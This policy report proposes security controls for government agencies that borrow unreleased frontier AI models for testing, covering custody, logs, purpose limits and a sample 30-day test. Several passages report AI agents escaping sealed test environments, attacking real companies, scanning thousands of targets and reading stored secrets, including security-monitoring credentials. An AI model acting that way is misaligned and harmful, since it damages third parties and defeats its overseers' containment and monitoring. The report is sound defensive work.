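The government rows have the most gaps, although governments borrow the more dangerous versions of the models. Officials have a fair reason to hide some terms, because revealing where a model without safeguards runs, or who can log in to it, would help a thief. They could publish an end date or a ban on operational use without that risk. Transluce published the main conditions of its access in a blog post a few weeks before its staff started.

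Penalties are the weakest part of all these terms. None of the public terms sets a penalty for an agency that borrows a model for testing and then uses it on a real target. A developer can refuse to lend its next model, which is a serious threat to a body like AISI that depends on loans, but much less of one to a government that can shut off the company's exports, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

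### Bills in Congress

A statute could fill some of these gaps, but the bills in Congress focus on giving the government more access. The most far-reaching is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it has not become law.

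Supporters of the bill can argue that a voluntary system lets a company refuse precisely when its model is most worrying. But the bill could leave the Energy Department with the weights of every leading American model, in addition to the developers' own copies. The programme would therefore need stronger custody rules than any government evaluator has published, and the bill's daily fines would apply only to developers.

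Congress also considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written CAISI's predecessor into law with a voluntary testing role. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. CAISI therefore still depends on the Commerce Secretary's instructions, which a new secretary could rewrite.

De Mooy describes two newer proposals, neither of which had passed when she wrote. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would bring transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The reporting bill would do more to control government testing if it also covered accidents in the government's own tests, since CAISI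 is part of the department that would have to notify Congress.

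## Controls for government evaluators of frontier models

Government evaluators could fill most of the gaps in these agreements with security rules that other fields already use. Several groups have published some of the rules a government would need when it borrows a dangerous model, but nobody has published a complete set.

The fullest list of controls comes from a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to identify the main risks of outside access, and matches them with controls such as logins that expire automatically and a duty to destroy data. Google funded the work, and it covers only private evaluators. The taskforce considered spies, criminals, competitors and careless staff, but not a government that borrows a model for testing and then decides to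 use it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for outside assessors who work inside an AI company. The rules that come closest to binding a government are Anthropic's, published in August 2026. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. The rules cover containment during a test but do not limit what the tester does with the results. RAND, an American research institute, has set out several ways to enforce AI security standards, but they apply to developers.

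Nobody has measured how much any of these controls lowers the chance of a leak. Hurel and colleagues describe their risk ratings as indicative. The best evidence comes from failures where a control was missing.

### Choosing what to borrow

An evaluator should write down its question before asking for a model, then request the least access that can answer it. Some questions need only a public product. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans despite the products' safeguards. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires a version without safeguards, but the developer can still host it. Few questions require the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the power to alter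 a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and plain queries as among the least risky.

Limiting evaluators to the access their question requires addresses a failure at the CIA, whose hacking unit let staff reach cyber weapons they did not need. The limit fails if the question is vague, because "assess the model's full capabilities" would justify asking for anything. Developers could also cite the limit to refuse reasonable requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that private evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's internals or training data, so they have usually had too little access. The limit also delays testing when evaluators discover halfway through that they need more access. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on how evaluators can request it.

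A written purpose limit should cover the test's outputs as well as the model, because an agency could otherwise return the model on time and keep using the exploits from the test. Biden's spyware order makes an agency describe the authorised uses of spyware it buys for testing, but does not restrict what the agency does with the results. A limit for AI would list the expected outputs, including transcripts, exploits, agent software and any retrained copy of the model, and name who may use each one and for what.

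The limit should also name the users the loan is meant to serve. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access by governments, independent evaluators and the security researchers who defend networks. A purpose as broad as "national security" would let one agency act in all three roles. Even a precise limit cannot control what testers remember. A strict one could also delay warnings to people who run vulnerable systems, so the limit should expressly allow the evaluator to share defensive findings.

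One body should hold the model and take questions from other agencies, and its access should end on a fixed date. If logins expire automatically, the test stops unless somebody acts to continue it. The FBI's licence for Pegasus, which apparently ran into a second year, instead needed somebody to act to stop it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend a checklist for closing access and a search for dormant accounts.

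A hard deadline can discourage testers from following up an unexpected result. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they needed six days instead of the planned two. An agreement could allow one extension, approved in writing by someone outside the test team. A single holder also creates a queue, so an agency with an urgent question may have to wait.

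Charnock and colleagues prefer permanent assessors, like the federal inspectors at American nuclear plants and the largest banks. That suits assessors who study a company's practices on the company's own devices, but it is a poor fit for a government office that has a model with its safeguards off, because each extra month raises the chance that the model will leak or be put to another use.

### Separating testers from operators

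Testers should not report to officials who run operations. Operational budgets should not fund tests, because an operational division that pays for a test will reasonably expect a tool in return. At the FBI, technical staff bought Pegasus, and the Criminal Investigative Division then argued for using it.

Separation also has to cover people who change jobs. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors must wait before joining a company they have inspected. Charnock and colleagues suggest the same for AI evaluators, to keep them from softening their findings in the hope of a job. A similar wait could apply to a government tester who moves to a hacking unit. Six months might be long enough for knowledge of hacking techniques to go out of date, but not for knowledge about pathogens.

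The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a check on the NSA director's control over which models count as covered. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models instead, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

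Separation on paper can break down in practice, as CAISI's reported informal line to a White House office suggests.

### Custody, networks and logs

Security should match the form of access. If the developer hosts the model, the evaluator mainly has to protect its accounts, with named users, hardware security keys and devices reserved for the test. Contractors need the same rules, as shown by the group that reached Mythos through a contractor's environment. A government copy of the weights needs much more protection. In 2024, RAND researchers described dozens of ways to steal weights and five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. A government copy needs at least as much protection as the developer gives its own, because a thief will choose the weaker one. Few agencies could afford this for a short test, which is another reason to leave the weights with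 the developer.

The test network should have no connection to the live internet. Under Anthropic's rules, its only outside link goes to the server that runs the model, and evaluators check this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They confirm that the exercise is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Prompts must state what the model may not do, instead of assuring it that the internet is out of reach. Anthropic's models had been given that assurance before they attacked real companies. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

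AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Cutting off internet access would have prevented both sets of incidents.

Isolation would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown flaw. Anthropic admits that it had also relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks evaluators to use a live monitor that ends a run when the model leaves its permitted scope. Isolation makes tests less realistic, because human attackers look things up and download tools, but evaluators can put copies of manuals and common tools on the test network.

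Evaluators should keep logs on a separate system that testers can read but not change. Without adequate records, the CIA could not tell how much Schulte had taken. The agents under test must not be able to reach the logs at all. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

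Charnock and colleagues point out that logs can show when evaluators go beyond the agreed work. This works only if somebody reads the logs. Anthropic's first review, in July, found breaches that dated back to April. A full log also records every successful attack, so it needs the same protection as the exploits.

### Ending a loan or changing its purpose

At the end of a test, the evaluator should delete the material it holds and prove that it has done so. Schulte was able to take more from the CIA because the agency had never restricted access to old data. An inventory made at the start helps the evaluator prove deletion, since an auditor can ask about every item on it, but a secret copy would not be listed.

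A better method is to make stray copies useless. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, using a key that it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how an evaluator can run a model inside one without seeing the weights. If the weights can be read only there, the evaluator has no usable copy after the enclave shuts down. Shutting it down does not delete exploits that have already left the enclave. Deletion also makes tests harder to repeat, so the evaluator should keep transcripts in a restricted archive with its own deletion date.

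An operational agency that wants the model should have to make a new request, and someone outside both that agency and the test team should decide on it. Biden's order on spyware, with its certification and waiting period, is a useful starting point. It lets a senior official waive the ban on risky spyware for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances when no feasible alternative exists. The official must notify the president within 72 hours.

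The order lists the NSA's director among the officials who may certify and waive, so the director could approve the agency's own request. A version for AI models should exclude the head of the requesting agency and require the developer's consent, because the developer lent the model for a different purpose. The approving official may still agree to every request, but would be named on each decision. In the FBI's case, by contrast, the staff planning to use Pegasus needed approvals mainly from within their own organisation. These controls would delay decisions by a few days.

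### Deadlines, audits and penalties

Evaluators should have a deadline for reporting an accident, perhaps 24 hours to tell the developer and any known victim. On the day AISI discovered its July incident, it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, but it did not tell OpenAI for six days. Agents work too fast for such delays. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

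OpenAI has since added monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if they have not resolved the alert by then (Fortune, September 2026). The reporting period should start when the monitor raises an alert. If it started when officials agreed that an incident had occurred, they could delay reporting by continuing to deliberate. Short deadlines produce false alarms, and staff who receive too many will start to ignore them.

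An auditor from outside the evaluator should compare the logs and inventory with the written purpose and report to legislators. In the United States, this could be GAO or a department's inspector general, who investigates the department from within. GAO's tests suggest it could do more than check paperwork. Legislators should learn how many models the evaluator borrowed, how many loans ran past their end dates, and how often an agency asked to change the purpose. Publishing these totals would reveal little about any individual test.

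Audits come late and may change nothing. ICE, for example, refused the inspector general's recommendation to stop using phone-location data. Auditors also need money and staff with security clearances. Britain's inspector of surveillance powers has taken on extra duties without funding for them.

Penalties would strengthen the other rules. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, so an evaluator who goes outside it loses that protection. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a nonprofit but is unlikely to deter an intelligence agency. A statute could make it an offence for an official to knowingly use a borrowed model on a real target without approval, as the surveillance act does for officials who knowingly spy outside its terms. Prosecutors would rarely bring such cases, because the evidence would often be secret.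 The law should punish concealment and deliberate misuse but not accidents that staff report promptly, because otherwise staff will stop reporting them.

### Three objections

Intelligence officials can object that a log visible to the developer would reveal a classified test. A list of questions about a particular weapon or network shows what the government knows and what worries it. One answer is to divide the log so that the developer sees which accounts were active and how much they used the model, while a cleared auditor sees the content.

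Trask and colleagues propose a technical control, which they tested with Google DeepMind. The developer puts its model into a secure enclave and the evaluator adds its questions. Each side checks a signed record of the enclave's software, and the code runs only after both have approved it. In the trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished questions on subjects including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, ran a similar test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which such enclaves added less than 5 per cent to the computing work.

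The trial is encouraging, but it falls short of what a classified test would need. The evaluators still had to trust Google because they could not inspect some of its proprietary code, the enclave ran in its cloud, and its services checked the signed record. The model fit on one chip, whereas the largest models need many connected machines. The method would also prevent the developer from seeing misuse. An enclave with no network connection could not be used to attack a live target, but an agency could take an exploit out of it and use it elsewhere unless only scores were allowed to leave.

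The second objection is that separation wastes scarce experts. Few people can attack a well-defended network, and many of them work for intelligence agencies. They can contribute without holding the model, as the National Cyber Security Centre does when it advises AISI on building cyber ranges. This still wastes some of their expertise, because people who design a range learn less than those who watch the model attack it. The waste is hardest to justify when the target is a classified network, and in that case the agency that protects the network should do the testing itself.

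The third objection concerns emergencies, when the evaluator may have the only usable tool. Suppose an attack shuts down several hospitals and only an unreleased model can find the flaw the attackers used. Helping the hospitals with their consent is defensive work. The approving official could allow it within hours, limited to named networks and a few days. An offensive request should meet the same conditions as a waiver under Biden's order. In either case, the developer can usually give the responding agency its own login, so the evaluator need not hand anything over. Trump's June order already directs CISA to help defenders obtain covered frontier models where appropriate. Anyone reading the yearly totals could see if emergency approvals became routine.

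### A 30-day test from start to finish

Suppose that CAISI wants to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The details below are illustrative.

| Term | What CAISI and the developer agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a well-defended company network without human help, and at what cost? |
| Access | The developer hosts a version with its hacking safeguards off. Five named users have logins that expire at midnight on day 30. A spending cap allows about 40 full runs. |
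| Staff | Four testers and a safety officer who can stop any run. Experts on loan from the NSA help build the range, leave before day 1 and get no login. |
| Network | A simulated company network, with one link out to the developer's server |
| Log | The developer records requests and answers. An official from another office keeps a second copy, along with the network traffic. |
| Outputs | Any agency may see the scores. Only the five users may see transcripts and exploits. |
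| Software flaws | Flaws in other companies' products are not confidential, and the developer may report them at once. |

CAISI also explains in its request why testing a version with safeguards would not answer the question. Before the loan starts, the testers try out the range with an older model so that they do not lose loan days to their own mistakes. The new model tries to escape on days 1 and 2. Testing then runs for 22 days, from day 3 to day 24, and the testers use the remaining days to check results and close down. Controls that took up many more days would damage the test, because the testers need time to repeat failed runs and follow up surprising results.

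On day 11 the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a commercial program on the range. The developer sees the flaw in the model's answers and tells the program's maker the same day. Because the maker now knows, the flaw falls outside the equities process and no agency can vote to keep it secret. If the developer could not see the answers, CAISI would have to submit the flaw to the secretariat that the NSA runs. The testers keep one encrypted copy of the exploit to check the repair.

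On day 20 an operational agency asks to keep the model. CAISI's director has no authority to agree, and records the request for the auditor and the developer. The agency can ask the developer for its own access, and an official outside both agencies decides whether it may use the model operationally. The test continues unchanged, and the agency receives the same scores as every other agency, with no transcripts and no briefing on the techniques that worked.

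The agency might instead press CAISI's superiors, who could order CAISI to ask for an extension. Only the developer can extend the logins, which makes an extension harder to get but doesn't rule it out, because the government can threaten the developer with export controls.

On day 30 the logins stop working and the developer confirms that no account remains open. The testers delete their working files. The transcripts go into the restricted archive for two years, and the remaining exploit must be deleted by day 90, or earlier if the repair is ready. An auditor checks the inventory against the storage system. By day 45 CAISI reports to the relevant committees in Congress, and its report covers the request on day 20. The public summary comes out once the developer has released the model.

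### The controls against past cases

The table shows whether each control would probably have caught or prevented the problem in three cases. For the NSA, the problem is that its use of Mythos reportedly spread from defensive testing to foreign networks.

| Control | FBI and Pegasus | Trenchant | NSA and Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Partly | No | No |
| Purpose limit | Yes | No | Yes |
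| Separate testers | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few holders and an end date | Yes | No | Partly |
| Secure custody | Already good | Partly | No known failure |
| Isolated network | No | No | Yes, if the NSA entered live networks |
| Protected logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion with proof | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Separate decision | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reporting deadline | No incident | Partly | No known incident |
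| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | Partly | No | Partly |

The controls suit the FBI's case best. A written purpose limit would have made the bureau choose at the start between the use it described to Israel and the testing it later described to the public. An end date would have made it decide whether to continue before paying for a second year. Separation would have kept the Criminal Investigative Division out of the evaluation, though the division could still have asked openly to buy spyware. The FBI's stages of approval already partly served as a separate decision.

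Most of the controls would not have stopped the thefts at Trenchant, whose general manager, Peter Williams, stole exploits despite the prospect of prison. He needed access to them for his job, and the company kept its own copies regardless of what its customers did with theirs. He also ran the inquiry into a suspected leak. Logs outside his control and an investigator who did not work for him might have exposed the thefts earlier. A government can require both in its contracts, but it has to rely on the supplier to carry them out.

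The controls would have done more to improve the record of what the NSA did than to change its conduct. A named official would have had to separately approve any move from testing Microsoft's software to attacking foreign networks. An auditor with the logs could have determined what Mythos did on the classified systems. But the NSA may lawfully hack foreign networks, so it could obtain a model for operations, and the rules on test loans would not apply. They would not have covered EternalBlue either, because the NSA held it for intelligence work.
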